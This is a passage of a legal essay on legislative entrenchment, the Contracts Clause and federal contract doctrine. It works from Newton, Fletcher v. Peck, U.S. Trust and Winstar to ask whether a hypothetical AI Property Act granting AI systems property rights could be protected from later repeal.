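American courts have generally held that one legislature cannot bind the next. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court held that a later Ohio legislature could move a county seat that an earlier statute had "permanently established" at Canfield. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues that this rule has no sound basis and that courts and scholars should abandon it.

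The US Constitution does not expressly forbid entrenched statutes. Point of Order's blog post *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes two scholars who find an implied ban in the procedure for constitutional amendment. They reason that a statute binding later Congresses works like an amendment, so by passing one Congress would amend the Constitution without the required votes. Posner and Vermeule reply that an entrenched statute is weaker than an amendment, because it cannot enlarge Congress's powers or remove a constitutional liberty.

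The older argument is that every legislature has equal authority, so none can bind the next. Posner and Vermeule answer that a rule letting each legislature bind its successors also treats them all alike. They add that a law that expires in five years is accepted as constitutional, even though it forces a later Congress to act if it wants to keep the law.

Posner and Vermeule's main example is a park. One legislature bans bicycles and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Another replaces the concrete paths with gravel, which makes cycling impractical until someone pays to repave them. Both obstruct a later majority that wants cycling, and Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow the gravel but forbid the two-thirds requirement. However, a bare majority that is willing to pay can repave the paths, but it can't lift the ban no matter how much it spends.

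Posner and Vermeule are more convincing about the benefits of making repeal harder. A lender might charge a government less interest if cancelling the debt took a supermajority. Similarly, an AI system might be more willing to trade with humans if repealing its rights took a supermajority. They also note that legislatures have many other ways to harm future generations, such as selling public land cheaply, and we generally trust them not to.

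Posner and Vermeule say that a later statute breaking an entrenchment clause would be illegal, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce the clause. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, thinks this makes their argument incoherent. He also worries about unfairness between generations and about interest groups locking in favours. Posner and Vermeule had answered that an interest group might pay more for an entrenched law but would then spend less defending it. That may be true of the group's spending, but it does not help the voters who are left with the law.

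Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, defend the traditional rule against entrenchment as part of the American constitutional system and democratic government. Without it, a party with a brief majority could keep its policies in force after voters had removed it from office. This objection is serious for AI property. Voters in 2027 would know little about how AI systems with property behave, and entrenchment might prevent voters in 2031 from acting on the much greater knowledge they would have by then. Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, adds that entrenchment tends to encourage small revisions when an outdated law may need a large one.

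Posner and Vermeule's strongest arguments are that the constitutional text does not address the question and that credible promises are valuable. Precedent supports their critics, who also have the better argument about accountability. Sterk's point about courts matters most to an AI system with $100 million at stake, because a law against confiscation would not protect the money if no judge would enforce it.

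### Supermajority rules that majorities got around

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 set elections five years apart. The Commons could call an early election if two-thirds of all its members (434 of 650) voted for it. The Act also allowed one if the government lost a vote of no confidence and nobody could form a new government within 14 days.

In 2019 Boris Johnson, who had no majority, asked three times for an early election under the two-thirds rule. He got 298 votes on 4 September, 293 on 9 September and 299 on 28 October. He won each vote but fell well short of the 434 he needed. On 29 October his government introduced a short bill that set an election for 12 December and needed only a simple majority. It passed the Commons that evening by 438 votes to 20 and became law on 31 October.

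The bill got more than two-thirds because the Labour opposition had decided to support an election. But the government no longer needed Labour's votes, since smaller opposition parties had already shown interest in a bill. The episode shows that a supermajority rule is useless if a simple majority can pass a statute that avoids it. It does not test Jennings's theory, because the 2011 Act had not tried to stop Parliament from legislating in the ordinary way. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in March 2022.

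Congress tried harder to protect one part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law. That part created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* explains that the board's process would start if projected growth in spending per patient exceeded a target. The board's proposed cuts would then take effect unless Congress acted to replace them. Doctors strongly opposed the board, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA, 2018) objected to giving such sweeping powers to 15 unelected people.

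The Act let Congress end the board's process by a special resolution. Members had to introduce it by 1 February 2017 and enact it by 15 August 2017, with three-fifths of all members in each house voting for it. The Act also barred both houses from considering bills that would change the fast-track procedure for the board's proposals, and let the Senate waive this bar only by a three-fifths vote.

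Congress missed the August deadline and repealed the board anyway. A separate repeal bill passed the House by 307 to 111 on 2 November 2017 but went no further. Congress then put the repeal into a large budget bill, which both houses passed early on 9 February 2018 and President Trump signed into law, according to the AMA's *Advocacy spotlight on Congress approves fifth spending bill* (2018). The Senate vote was 71 to 28. The House vote was 240 to 186, short of the 261 needed for three-fifths of all members.

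The restrictions were weak because, as the Act itself acknowledged, they were rules of the two houses, and either house could change its own rules at any time. The board was also easy to abolish because it had few supporters and, as AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) notes, never came into operation. Repealing AI property rights, by contrast, would take something away from whoever held them.

The US Senate's rule on ending debate, which Posner and Vermeule call a classic entrenchment, was protected from amendment by a simple majority, but a simple majority could still reinterpret it. Ending debate on most business took 60 votes, and under a separate rule the Senate's rules continued unless changed as the rules themselves provided. In November 2013 a Democratic majority voted 52 to 48 to reinterpret the rule on ending debate so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. In April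 2017 a Republican majority did the same for Supreme Court nominees, also by 52 to 48. Neither majority changed the rule's text.

### A two-thirds clause for the AI Property Act

A drafter who had studied these cases might add this sentence to the 2027 Act:

"No bill that repeals or amends this Act, including this section, or that takes property held under this Act, shall become law unless two-thirds of all members of each house vote for it."

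The words "including this section" are meant to prevent a repeat of Queensland in 1908. Posner and Vermeule make the same point with their bicycle ban. A clause that covers itself doesn't need a second clause to protect it, a third to protect the second, and so on.

A bare majority in 2031 could ignore the sentence and pass a bill that confiscates the property "notwithstanding" the 2027 Act. In Congress it would probably succeed, because courts would follow *Newton* and treat the clause as void. A British court would face the question that Lady Hale left open, but it might avoid answering, because British judges traditionally accept the official copy of an Act and do not investigate how Parliament passed it. In Ceylon the judges only had to look for the Speaker's certificate. The drafter should therefore require a certificate as well, although a majority could ignore that too.

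If courts did enforce the clause, the majority could look for ways around it. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that evades the bicycle ban by renaming the park a "recreational area". The legislature of 2031 could narrow the definition of an AI system in another statute, stop funding the register, or impose a 95 percent tax and deny that it had taken anything. Posner and Vermeule think courts could recognise such tricks, as they do with tax avoidance, and they are probably right about the crude tricks. Taxes are harder to deal with, because a clause broad enough to cover every tax on AI systems would require a two-thirds vote for a good deal of ordinary budgeting.

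The majority might also change who votes, as South Africa's government did in 1955. A British government could not easily change who votes in the Commons, but a prime minister can advise the monarch to create new members of the Lords.

An enforceable clause would still be valuable in ordinary times. No British party has won two-thirds of the seats in the Commons since the Second World War. Labour won 411 in its 2024 landslide, 23 short of that threshold. A government elected on a promise to abolish AI property would need votes from its opponents. It would be most likely to get them after the kind of frightening attack that Salib and Goldstein expect to unite people.

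## The view that a grant or contract can bind a state

A state legislature that cannot protect a statute from repeal may still be able to protect what it gave away or promised while the statute was in force. This doctrine grew out of a corrupt land sale and rests on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which bars states from passing any "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts". Under the clause, a state could repeal its AI Property Act by a bare majority and still have to leave some of an AI system's property alone.

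### The Yazoo land sale

In January 1795 the Georgia legislature sold 35 million acres of the Yazoo region, in what is now Alabama and Mississippi, to four land companies at a very low price. Most of the legislators who voted for the sale had taken bribes or owned stakes in the companies, according to *Fletcher v. Peck* (2020), a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the US federal courts' research agency.

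When the bribery came out, voters removed several of these lawmakers, and in February 1796 a new legislature declared the sale void. It also ordered officials to burn the 1795 law in public and to strike the deeds from the state's records, and it barred buyers from using their deeds in Georgia's courts to prove title. It offered refunds only from purchase money still in the treasury, and only to buyers who asked within eight months.

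The companies had already begun reselling the land. The tract that led to the lawsuit passed to a speculator named James Greenleaf in August 1795 and then to several other owners. John Peck of Massachusetts acquired a share of it in 1800, nearly five years after the repeal, and in 1803 he sold 15,000 acres to Robert Fletcher of New Hampshire for $3,000. Peck promised in the deed that no later Georgia statute had lawfully impaired the title, and Fletcher sued him for breaking that promise. The two men were probably cooperating, since both would gain if a court upheld the Yazoo titles. One Supreme Court justice complained that the dispute looked like "a mere feigned case".

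### Marshall's two grounds

In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Peck. Chief Justice Marshall agreed that one legislature can repeal another's general laws, but wrote that "if an act be done under a law, a succeeding legislature cannot undo it". Georgia could repeal the 1795 statute to prevent further sales under it, but its governor had already conveyed this land, and no statute could change that fact. Marshall added that a legislature with the power to take back this land could take anybody's.

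The bribery made the case harder. Marshall conceded that Georgia might have had good reason to cancel the sale if this affected only the people who paid the bribes. But Greenleaf had bought without knowing about the bribes, and under ordinary property law a buyer who pays in good faith gets a good title and can pass it on. Peck needed that rule because he almost certainly knew about the repeal by 1800. Marshall also refused to investigate the legislators' motives in a suit between two private people.

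Chief Justice Marshall gave two reasons why Georgia could not take the land back, and he did not choose between them: "general principles which are common to our free institutions" and the Contracts Clause. He reasoned that a grant is a contract the parties have already carried out, and that anyone who grants property implicitly promises not to reclaim it. The clause covers contracts in general, with no exception for a state's own contracts.

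Justice William Johnson relied on general principles alone. He doubted that a conveyance leaves any obligation once the land has changed hands. He also argued that a legislature can give away the state's property but not its power to govern. On his view, a legislature could always change its rules about whether AI systems may own things, but it could not take back land it had already deeded to one.

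A historical objection to Marshall's use of the clause is that the framers may have been thinking mainly of laws that let debtors escape their creditors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Obligation of Contracts Clause* (2025), an essay by the law professor Richard Epstein, recounts that Rufus King proposed such a clause at the Constitutional Convention to stop states interfering in "private contracts". The final text does not contain the word "private", however, which supports Marshall.

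The appeal to general principles had judicial support in 1810. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Samuel Chase wrote that no legislature could rightfully take property from one person and give it to another, even if no written constitution forbade it. Later judges mostly abandoned this idea. By 1837, according to the official summary of the Court's decision in *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge*, it was settled that a state law could take away vested rights without violating the federal Constitution, unless it also impaired a contract. The Fourteenth Amendment has since added other limits on the states, but a claimant who relies on *Fletcher* today needs a grant or a contract.

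The speculators won the case but did not get the land. Georgia had ceded the region to the federal government in 1802, and in 1814 Congress settled their claims with money.

### A tax exemption and a college charter

Marshall soon applied the clause to a promise about taxes. In 1758 the remaining Delaware Indians of New Jersey agreed to give up their claims to the southern part of the colony in return for a tract where they could live. The Act that carried out the deal provided that this land "shall not hereafter be subject to any tax". In 1801 the Delawares, who wanted to join another Native community in New York, got the state's permission to sell the land, and in 1803 George Painter and others bought it. The legislature repealed the exemption the next year and demanded taxes from the new owners.

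In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Jersey v. Wilson* (1812), Marshall held the repeal void because the Delawares had given up other land for the exemption, which made it part of a contract. The exemption belonged to the land rather than to them personally, which benefited them by raising the price they could get. New Jersey could have made them surrender the exemption before letting them sell, but it had not.

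An AI system could use the same technique. If a state attached its promise to an asset, the promise would pass to a human buyer and could keep some of its value even after a legislature abolished the legal status of the system that first received it. The New Jersey exemption eventually ended. In *Given v. Wright* (1886), the Supreme Court inferred from the owners' payment of taxes on the land for about 60 years that they had surrendered the exemption.

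*Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) extended the clause to corporate charters. A royal charter of 1769 had placed the college under twelve trustees, who chose their own successors. In 1816 New Hampshire raised the number to 21, let the state's executive appoint the new ones, and created a board of 25 overseers to control the trustees' most important decisions. The existing trustees sued to recover the college's records and seal. Marshall held that the charter was a contract because donors had given property in reliance on it, according to the excerpts in Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause*. New Hampshire had inherited the Crown's obligations under the charter, so its new laws did not bind the trustees.

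Marshall also accepted a limit on the clause, which protects contracts about property but leaves states free to change what he called their "civil institutions". Marriage came up in the argument as an example, because it is a kind of contract and yet states can change their divorce laws. An AI system would want a court to compare its registration to Dartmouth's charter, while the state would compare it to marriage, a status that the legislature defines for everyone and can redefine. The state has the better argument if any system can register by filing a form, because then nobody has given anything in return for the status.

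Justice Joseph Story, who had been Peck's lawyer in *Fletcher*, wrote in a separate opinion that a legislature could keep the power to alter a charter by reserving it in the grant. Many states now do this through reservation clauses.

### Why judges read grants narrowly

As grants gained more protection, judges became more reluctant to find promises in them. Rhode Island chartered the Providence Bank in 1791 and began taxing banks in 1822, first at 50 cents per $1,000 of capital and later at $1.25. At the higher rate, a bank with $500,000 of capital owed $625 a year. The bank objected more to the principle of the tax than to the amount. Its charter let it do business for its shareholders' profit, and it argued that a state with any power to tax that business could tax it out of existence.

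In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Providence Bank v. Alpheus Billings and Thomas G. Pittman* (1830), Marshall found no promise about tax in the bank's charter and refused to imply one. He said courts should not presume that a state has given up its power to tax, because the whole community has an interest in that power. He distinguished *Wilson*, where the legislature had expressly granted a tax exemption. He accepted that states might abuse the power to tax, but thought that without an express contract the only protection was the legislature's wisdom and its relations with its constituents.

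The bank's side had pointed out that political accountability protects voters in general but may do little for the holder of a particular contract right. The point is stronger for an AI system, which has no vote. If the AI Property Act contains no promise about tax, *Providence Bank* would be the state's best precedent for a 95 percent tax on everything the system owns.

The Charles River Bridge case applied the same approach to competition. Massachusetts chartered a company in 1785 to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown, and in 1792 it extended the charter to 70 years from the bridge's opening. In 1828 the legislature let another company build the Warren Bridge, which began about 90 yards away on the Charlestown side. The new bridge became free to cross once its tolls had covered its costs, and travellers stopped paying to use the old one. This made the older company's charter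 worthless, although Massachusetts had not revoked any part of it.

Roger Taney, Marshall's successor as Chief Justice, wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that judges should resolve any ambiguity in a public grant in favour of the public. The company had a right to collect tolls, but the state had never promised not to authorise a competitor. Taney worried that if courts read such promises into grants, the old turnpike companies would ask them to stop the railways that had replaced the turnpikes. Story dissented, arguing that investors would be unwilling to pay for public works if a state could then ruin their investment by authorising a competitor.

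Story was probably right that the decision made such investments riskier, but Taney's rule at least lets investors protect themselves by asking for an express promise. The editor's notes to the U.S. Supreme Court report describe a later charter that barred any other bridge within two miles, which the Court treated as a contract the legislature could not break. Decisions like these produced the unmistakability doctrine, under which a government gives up a sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. A lawyer for an AI system would therefore have to list every way a later legislature might make the system's property worthless, and would probably miss some.

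### The modern test: whether there is a contract

Courts applying the Contracts Clause now ask whether a contract exists, whether the new law substantially impairs it, and, if so, whether the impairment is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose.

Claims that rest on a statute often fail immediately, because courts presume that a statute creates no contract. In *Dodge v. Board of Education* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that cut retired Chicago teachers' annuities from as much as $1,500 a year to $500. It treated the earlier pension law as a policy the legislature was free to change.

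*National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1985) concerned the 1970 Act that created Amtrak, the national passenger railway. Private railway companies had joined Amtrak to escape their loss-making passenger services, and they objected when Congress later increased what they owed it. The Court found no clear sign that Congress had meant to bind itself by contract, and Congress had expressly kept the power to amend the Act. The Contracts Clause does not apply to Congress, but courts use the same presumption against reading a statute as a contract in cases about states.

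A sufficiently explicit statute can overcome the presumption. Indiana's teacher tenure law of 1927 described a permanent teacher's position as an indefinite contract and used the word "contract" repeatedly. In *Indiana ex rel. Anderson v. Brand* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this law had created a contract, so the state's later repeal could not by itself take tenure away from a teacher who already had it. *United States Trust Company of New York v. New Jersey* (1977) cites both *Dodge* and *Brand* for the general rule that a statute is a contract when its language and the circumstances show that the legislature intended to create contractual rights enforceable against the state.

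### Whether the new law substantially impairs the contract

*Allied Structural Steel v. Spannaus* (1978) is a standard example of a substantial impairment. Minnesota required certain companies that closed their offices in the state to fund pensions their own plans had not promised. The Court held that Minnesota could not do this. In the excerpt that Oregon State University reprints, the Court found that the law had made a "severe, permanent, and immediate change" in the relationship between employer and employees.

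In 2018 the Court decided its first Contracts Clause case in 25 years, according to the Constitutional Law Reporter's *Sveen v Melin Is First Contracts Clause Case in Decades*. Mark Sveen bought a life insurance policy in 1998 and named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary. In 2002 Minnesota passed a law under which divorce automatically cancels a spouse's designation as beneficiary. The couple divorced in 2007, and Sveen died in 2011 without changing the policy. Melin claimed the money, and so did Sveen's two children from an earlier marriage.

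In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018) the Court ruled 8–1 for the children. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the law did not substantially impair the contract, because most divorced people do not want to enrich their former spouses and divorce courts had always been able to cancel a beneficiary. Her main point, in Oregon State University's excerpt of the opinion, was that Sveen could have undone the law's effect by sending his insurer a form. Since the 1800s, the Court had upheld laws that imposed minor paperwork, including one that made landowners record their deeds or risk losing the land to a later buyer.

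Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented. He thought that choosing who gets paid is the whole point of a life insurance policy, so a law that changes the recipient must substantially impair the contract. He also argued that the modern test is hard to reconcile with the clause's absolute wording, and that Minnesota could have achieved its aim by making sure divorcing couples reviewed their policies. JD Supra's *Sveen v. Melin* notes that the majority left open whether to revise the last part of the test. A return to the absolute wording would help any AI system that had a contract, but so far only Gorsuch has called for it in a Supreme Court opinion of this kind. Epstein's 2025 essay for the Heritage Foundation cites no newer Supreme Court decision on the clause.

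### Whether the impairment is reasonable and necessary

When a state changes private contracts, judges mostly accept the legislature's view of what the public needs, as they did when Minnesota delayed mortgage foreclosures during the Depression (*Blaisdell*, 1934). They are more suspicious when a state tries to escape its own debts.

*U.S. Trust* is the leading case on a state's own promises. In 1962 New York and New Jersey wanted the Port Authority, an agency they run jointly, to take over a struggling commuter railway and build the World Trade Center. The agency needed to sell bonds, but investors feared it would spend the revenues that secured them on railways that lost money. The two states therefore promised bondholders that the agency would not use pledged revenues for more passenger railways if total annual losses would exceed a tenth of its reserve fund. The fund held $69 million,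 so the limit was about $6.9 million a year, and the agency expected the commuter railway alone to lose about $6.6 million.

In 1974 both states repealed the promise retroactively so they could subsidise public transport with higher bridge and tunnel tolls. The U.S. Supreme Court held New Jersey's repeal unconstitutional. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that complete deference would be inappropriate when a state's financial interest is at stake, because a government "can always find a use for extra money".

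Blackmun found the repeal unnecessary because the states could have weakened the promise without abolishing it, or paid for public transport with taxes on petrol and parking. He also found the repeal unreasonable, because everyone involved in 1962 had known that commuter railways lose money. Public concern about pollution and energy had grown since then, but he considered this a change of degree and not of kind. He contrasted *El Paso v. Simmons* (1965), in which the Court had let Texas limit an old right of defaulting land buyers to reclaim their plots. That right had produced windfalls for speculators that nobody foresaw when the state granted it.

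The decision is somewhat weak support for a promise that has to last for decades. Only four of the nine justices joined the majority, while three dissented and two took no part. Justice William Brennan, writing for the dissenters, objected that the Court was letting one legislature's bargain frustrate its successors' policies even though the bondholders had suffered little harm. The bonds had kept their A rating. Epstein thinks the Court has "effectively gutted" the clause for broad classes of existing contracts, but he agrees that it remains more protective when a state breaks its own promises.

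### The AI Property Act without a contract

Suppose a US state passes the AI Property Act in 2027, which lets any system register and own property, and the state receives nothing in return except perhaps a small fee. In 2031 it repeals the Act and takes a registered system's $60 million in bonds and $40 million in hardware. A court would very probably follow *Dodge* and find that the Act was not a contract. Even if the Act described itself as permanent, that would not help the system much, since the Ohio statute in *Newton* did the same and still did not bind later legislatures.

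The system might have other contracts, however. If the state issued the $60 million in bonds, it owes that money under an ordinary debt contract, and *U.S. Trust* would make the debt hard to cancel. If the bonds are federal, the state has made no promise about them. The system also bought its hardware from a private seller. A law that voided the sale would impair that contract, but the 2031 Act leaves the sale valid and takes the hardware from its present owner, which is mainly a Takings Clause question.

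The system may also have unfinished contracts with private parties. For example, it may have delivered a vaccine to a drug company in 2030 and still be owed three years of computing time. In *U.S. Trust*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that laws about enforcing contracts can become part of the contracts people make under them, so a repeal that stopped the system from suing would probably impair its contract with the drug company. But a court would be more willing to accept the state's reasons for interfering with a private contract than with one of the state's own.

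### The same property with a signed contract

Suppose the state also signs an agreement with the system in 2027. The system designs a flood-warning network that would otherwise have cost the state $5 million. In return, the state promises that until 2047 it will not take the system's property or cancel its title, and that it will not tax the system more heavily than a corporation.

If a court accepts that an AI system can be a party, it should find a contract here. The state made an explicit promise and received something valuable in return, as New Jersey did in 1758 and 1962. The limit on taxation addresses the problem in *Providence Bank*. The impairment would also be substantial, because the 2031 Act takes everything the agreement was supposed to protect.

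A more careful legislature might require AI systems to renew their registration each January or forfeit their property. The state could cite *Sveen* and call this a minor paperwork requirement. A system that lost $100 million over a missed form would argue that its case is nothing like the Minnesota law in *Sveen*, but courts in the older recording cases sometimes tolerated harsh consequences. The risk would be greatest for a system whose operator had switched it off in January.

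The state would also have to justify breaking its promise. If it mainly wanted the $100 million, it should lose under *U.S. Trust*. If it pointed to public fear of AI, the system could reply that people were already afraid of AI when the state signed the agreement. The state would have a better case if AI systems had since become dangerous in a way nobody had anticipated. Even then, it would need to explain why it took the property instead of restricting how the system used it.

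The system would probably keep its bonds but might well lose the $40 million of computing hardware. Blackmun observed in *U.S. Trust* that a state's promise to keep a facility running could not stop it from closing the facility for health or safety reasons, whereas the promise to the bondholders was purely financial. A promise never to interfere with the hardware looks more like the promise about the facility. *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), in which the Court let a state revoke a lottery company's charter, supports the same conclusion.

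### Congress, future contracts and compensation

The Contracts Clause restricts only the states. If Congress passed the AI Property Act and later repealed it, an AI system would need a different legal argument to challenge the repeal, even if it had a signed contract with the federal government.

The clause also protects only contracts that already exist. In *Ogden v. Saunders* (1827), a divided Court allowed a state bankruptcy law to apply to debts incurred after the law passed. New York and New Jersey relied on the same principle in 1973, a year before the retroactive repeal, when they withdrew their 1962 promise from bonds that the Port Authority had not yet sold. The U.S. Supreme Court had no doubt that they could do this and held that buyers of the later bonds were not parties to the promise.

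A state could therefore honour its agreement with the system that designed the flood-warning network but refuse to sign any more, leaving a system built in 2032 without one. This is a serious gap, because Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on a long series of future trades. A 20-year agreement might cover many of those trades, but only for systems that had signed one before the legislature changed its mind.

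Even a system with a valid agreement might lose the property. Contract rights are a form of property, as Blackmun noted, and a state can take them for a public purpose if it pays just compensation, which New Jersey had not offered its bondholders. The legislature of 2031 could therefore take the hardware despite the promise if it paid for it.

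## The view that repeal is allowed but must be paid for

The Contracts Clause does not bind Congress, so an AI system that held property under a federal AI Property Act would have to rely mainly on the Fifth Amendment. That amendment contains the Takings Clause and also forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. Judges have generally read it to allow a later Congress to repeal what an earlier one enacted, but if the earlier one also made a contract, the government may owe money for breaking it.

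### Soldiers' insurance and gold bonds

During the First World War the government sold soldiers life and disability insurance at peacetime rates and without a medical examination. The soldiers paid monthly premiums, and the government bore the extra cost of wartime deaths and injuries. In March 1933 Congress, trying to save money, repealed the laws behind one class of these policies, using thirteen words in a long section about veterans' benefits. Two of the insured men had died in 1924 and 1929, and their beneficiaries sued for the money.

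In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that soldiers' insurance policies were contracts, which the Fifth Amendment protects as property. Congress could cut pensions, because they were gifts that created no vested right, but the soldiers had paid for their insurance. Brandeis called cancelling contracts to reduce spending "an act of repudiation". He left open an exception for the police power (the power to protect public health and safety) or another "paramount power", but the government had not invoked one.

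An AI Property Act that let any system own things for free would look more like the pensions than the insurance.

Brandeis also described a serious weakness in federal promises. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and Congress can withdraw that consent even from people it owes money, leaving only a moral obligation to pay them. The beneficiaries won because Congress had tried to abolish the debt and had not separately tried to stop them from suing. A later Congress could bar the lawsuits instead, but it would then be refusing to pay a debt that still existed.

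In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court considered John Perry's $10,000 government war bond from 1918, which promised repayment in gold coin "of the present standard of value". In 1933 Congress declared that all borrowers, including the government, could repay their debts in ordinary currency, dollar for dollar. The following January the President cut the gold dollar from 25.8 grains to 15 5/21 grains. Each old gold dollar therefore contained as much gold as about 1.69 new ones. Perry demanded $16,931.25, but the Treasury offered him $10,000.

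Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed with Perry about the Constitution. Congress could override gold clauses in private contracts, because private parties make their contracts subject to its power over money. But Congress also has the power to borrow "on the credit of the United States", and Hughes thought this pledge would be worthless if Congress could later rewrite the terms. He reasoned that if Congress could change the standard of payment, it could also change the amount. At the time of the 1933 resolution, about $21 billion of federal debt carried a similar gold clause.

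Hughes then held that Perry could recover nothing extra, because a person who sues for breach of contract can recover only an actual loss. Congress had lawfully taken gold coin out of circulation and restricted its export, so Perry could not have sold the coins abroad at a higher price. He also had not shown that $10,000 in paper bought any less inside the country than the gold coin would have. Hughes thought paying him the other $6,931.25 would be "unjustified enrichment". In a companion case, *Nortz v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim of a man who held gold certificates, because he would have had to hand any coin he received to the Treasury for the same number of paper dollars.

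Justice Harlan Stone voted against Perry but did not endorse Hughes's constitutional ruling. He remarked that Perry would not benefit from learning that he had an inviolable right when the Court was denying him any remedy. Four justices dissented in all the gold cases. James McReynolds wrote for them that the measures would cause confiscation and "repudiation of national obligations".

*Perry* helps an AI system if its $60 million of bonds are federal, because Congress cannot simply cancel them. But Hughes's reasoning about loss is worrying. Congress could forbid AI systems to sell bonds or rent out hardware, and a year later take the system's bonds and hardware. The government would then argue that the system had lost very little, since it could no longer lawfully do much with either.

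### Promises that a court will not infer

The government's usual defence in these cases is the unmistakability doctrine from the state charter cases. It keeps judges from finding that a government gave up a power by accident, and lets them avoid the harder constitutional question of whether the government could give up that power at all.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), oil companies had leased tribal land in return for royalties and other payments. When the tribe later taxed the oil and gas they extracted, the companies argued that the leases had settled what they owed. The Court ruled for the tribe because the leases did not mention taxes, and a sovereign power remains in force "unless surrendered in unmistakable terms".

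Four years later the Court applied the same rule to Congress in *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment*, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 87-10c*. A 1950 law let states enrol their employees in Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, and withdraw them on two years' notice. By the early 1980s so many public employers were leaving that Congress expected the programme to lose between $500 million and $1 billion a year. In 1983 Congress abolished the right to leave, even for employers that had already given notice. California had given notice for 71 local bodies with about 34,000 employees.

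A trial judge held that California's agreement gave it a contractual right to leave and that Congress had taken this right without compensation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Lewis Powell noted that Congress had reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the Social Security Act, and that California had signed its agreement "in conformity with" that law. He added that the exit clause merely copied the statute, and California had not bargained for it or given anything separate in return. The soldiers in *Lynch*, by contrast, had paid premiums, and Perry's bond was a loan.

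If the AI Property Act reserved Congress's right to amend it, as many federal statutes do, a registration certificate that repeated the Act's promises would give an AI system no more protection than the Act itself. Congress could change both at once.

### The bargain with the savings and loans

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, made home loans from deposits insured by a government agency, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old fixed-rate mortgages earned. About 435 thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983. In 1985 regulators estimated that closing every insolvent thrift would cost $15.8 billion, but the FSLIC had only $4.55 billion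 in reserves.

The regulators therefore looked for healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. A failing thrift owed more than it owned, and the FSLIC lacked the cash to make up the difference, so it offered buyers favourable accounting instead. When a company pays more for a business than its assets are worth, accountants record the excess as an asset called goodwill, which normally reflects advantages such as reputation and loyal customers. The regulators let buyers record a failed thrift's shortfall as goodwill and count it towards the capital that every thrift had to hold as a cushion against losses.

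Glendale Federal, for example, had a net worth of $277 million in 1981 when it took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the special treatment, the combined thrift would have been insolvent by about $460 million on its first day. The regulators let Glendale count the goodwill as capital and write it off over 40 years. This let them avoid closing the Florida thrift, which Glendale's accountants thought would cost the FSLIC about $800 million after it sold the assets.

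The timing also let buyers report paper profits in the early years. The mortgages they acquired were worth less than their face value, and buyers could book the difference as a gain over about seven years, while they could usually spread the cost of the goodwill over a much longer period.

Two other buyers joined the litigation. Investors formed Winstar Corporation to acquire a failing Minnesota thrift in 1984. The Statesman Group took over four thrifts in Florida and Iowa in 1988, and the FSLIC let Statesman count $26 million of the agency's own contribution as permanent capital.

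Congress ended these arrangements in 1989 with a statute called FIRREA. It required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3 percent of their assets and did not let them count goodwill toward that capital, apart from a temporary allowance that ran out by 1995. More than 500 thrifts reported missing at least one of the new capital requirements. Regulators seized and liquidated the Winstar and Statesman thrifts, while Glendale survived by raising a large amount of private capital. All three companies sued for breach of contract, seeking money rather than an exemption from the new law.

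The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. The government argued that the merger documents had only described the accounting policy of the time. Justice David Souter found this "fundamentally implausible", because capital rules changed often and Glendale would hardly have risked its existence on a policy that might change the next month. So the government had broken its contracts, unless one of its special defences applied.

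### Four opinions on unmistakable promises

Souter wrote the main opinion, but only three other justices joined him on this issue. He treated the government's promise as a kind of insurance. He borrowed an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written that a person can make a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can make it rain, so the promise means the person will pay if it stays dry. Similarly, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the capital rules, but they could promise to cover the buyers' losses if it did.

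Souter concluded that the unmistakability doctrine did not apply, because in his view it matters only when enforcing a contract would block a sovereign power. An order to refund a tax would do this, because the government would have to return the money the tax had raised, but enforcing an ordinary contract to buy food for the army would not. The thrifts' claims would not block a sovereign power either, since FIRREA would stay in force and Glendale would still have to meet the new capital rules. Souter accepted that having to pay damages might discourage useful regulation, but he thought it would be worse if the government became an unreliable contracting partner, because companies would then charge more to deal with it.

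Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined on this issue by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He argued that a court cannot tell whether damages amount to an exemption until it has calculated them, which is too late if the doctrine is supposed to help the court interpret the contract. He also thought lawyers could easily avoid Souter's test. A railway that objected to a tax could claim that the city had implicitly promised to compensate it for tax increases, and seek damages equal to the tax. Rehnquist said this had an "Alice in Wonderland aspect". He noted that the Court had applied the doctrine against the Cherokee Nation in 1987, even though the Nation had asked only for compensation for damage to its riverbed from federal work on the Arkansas River.

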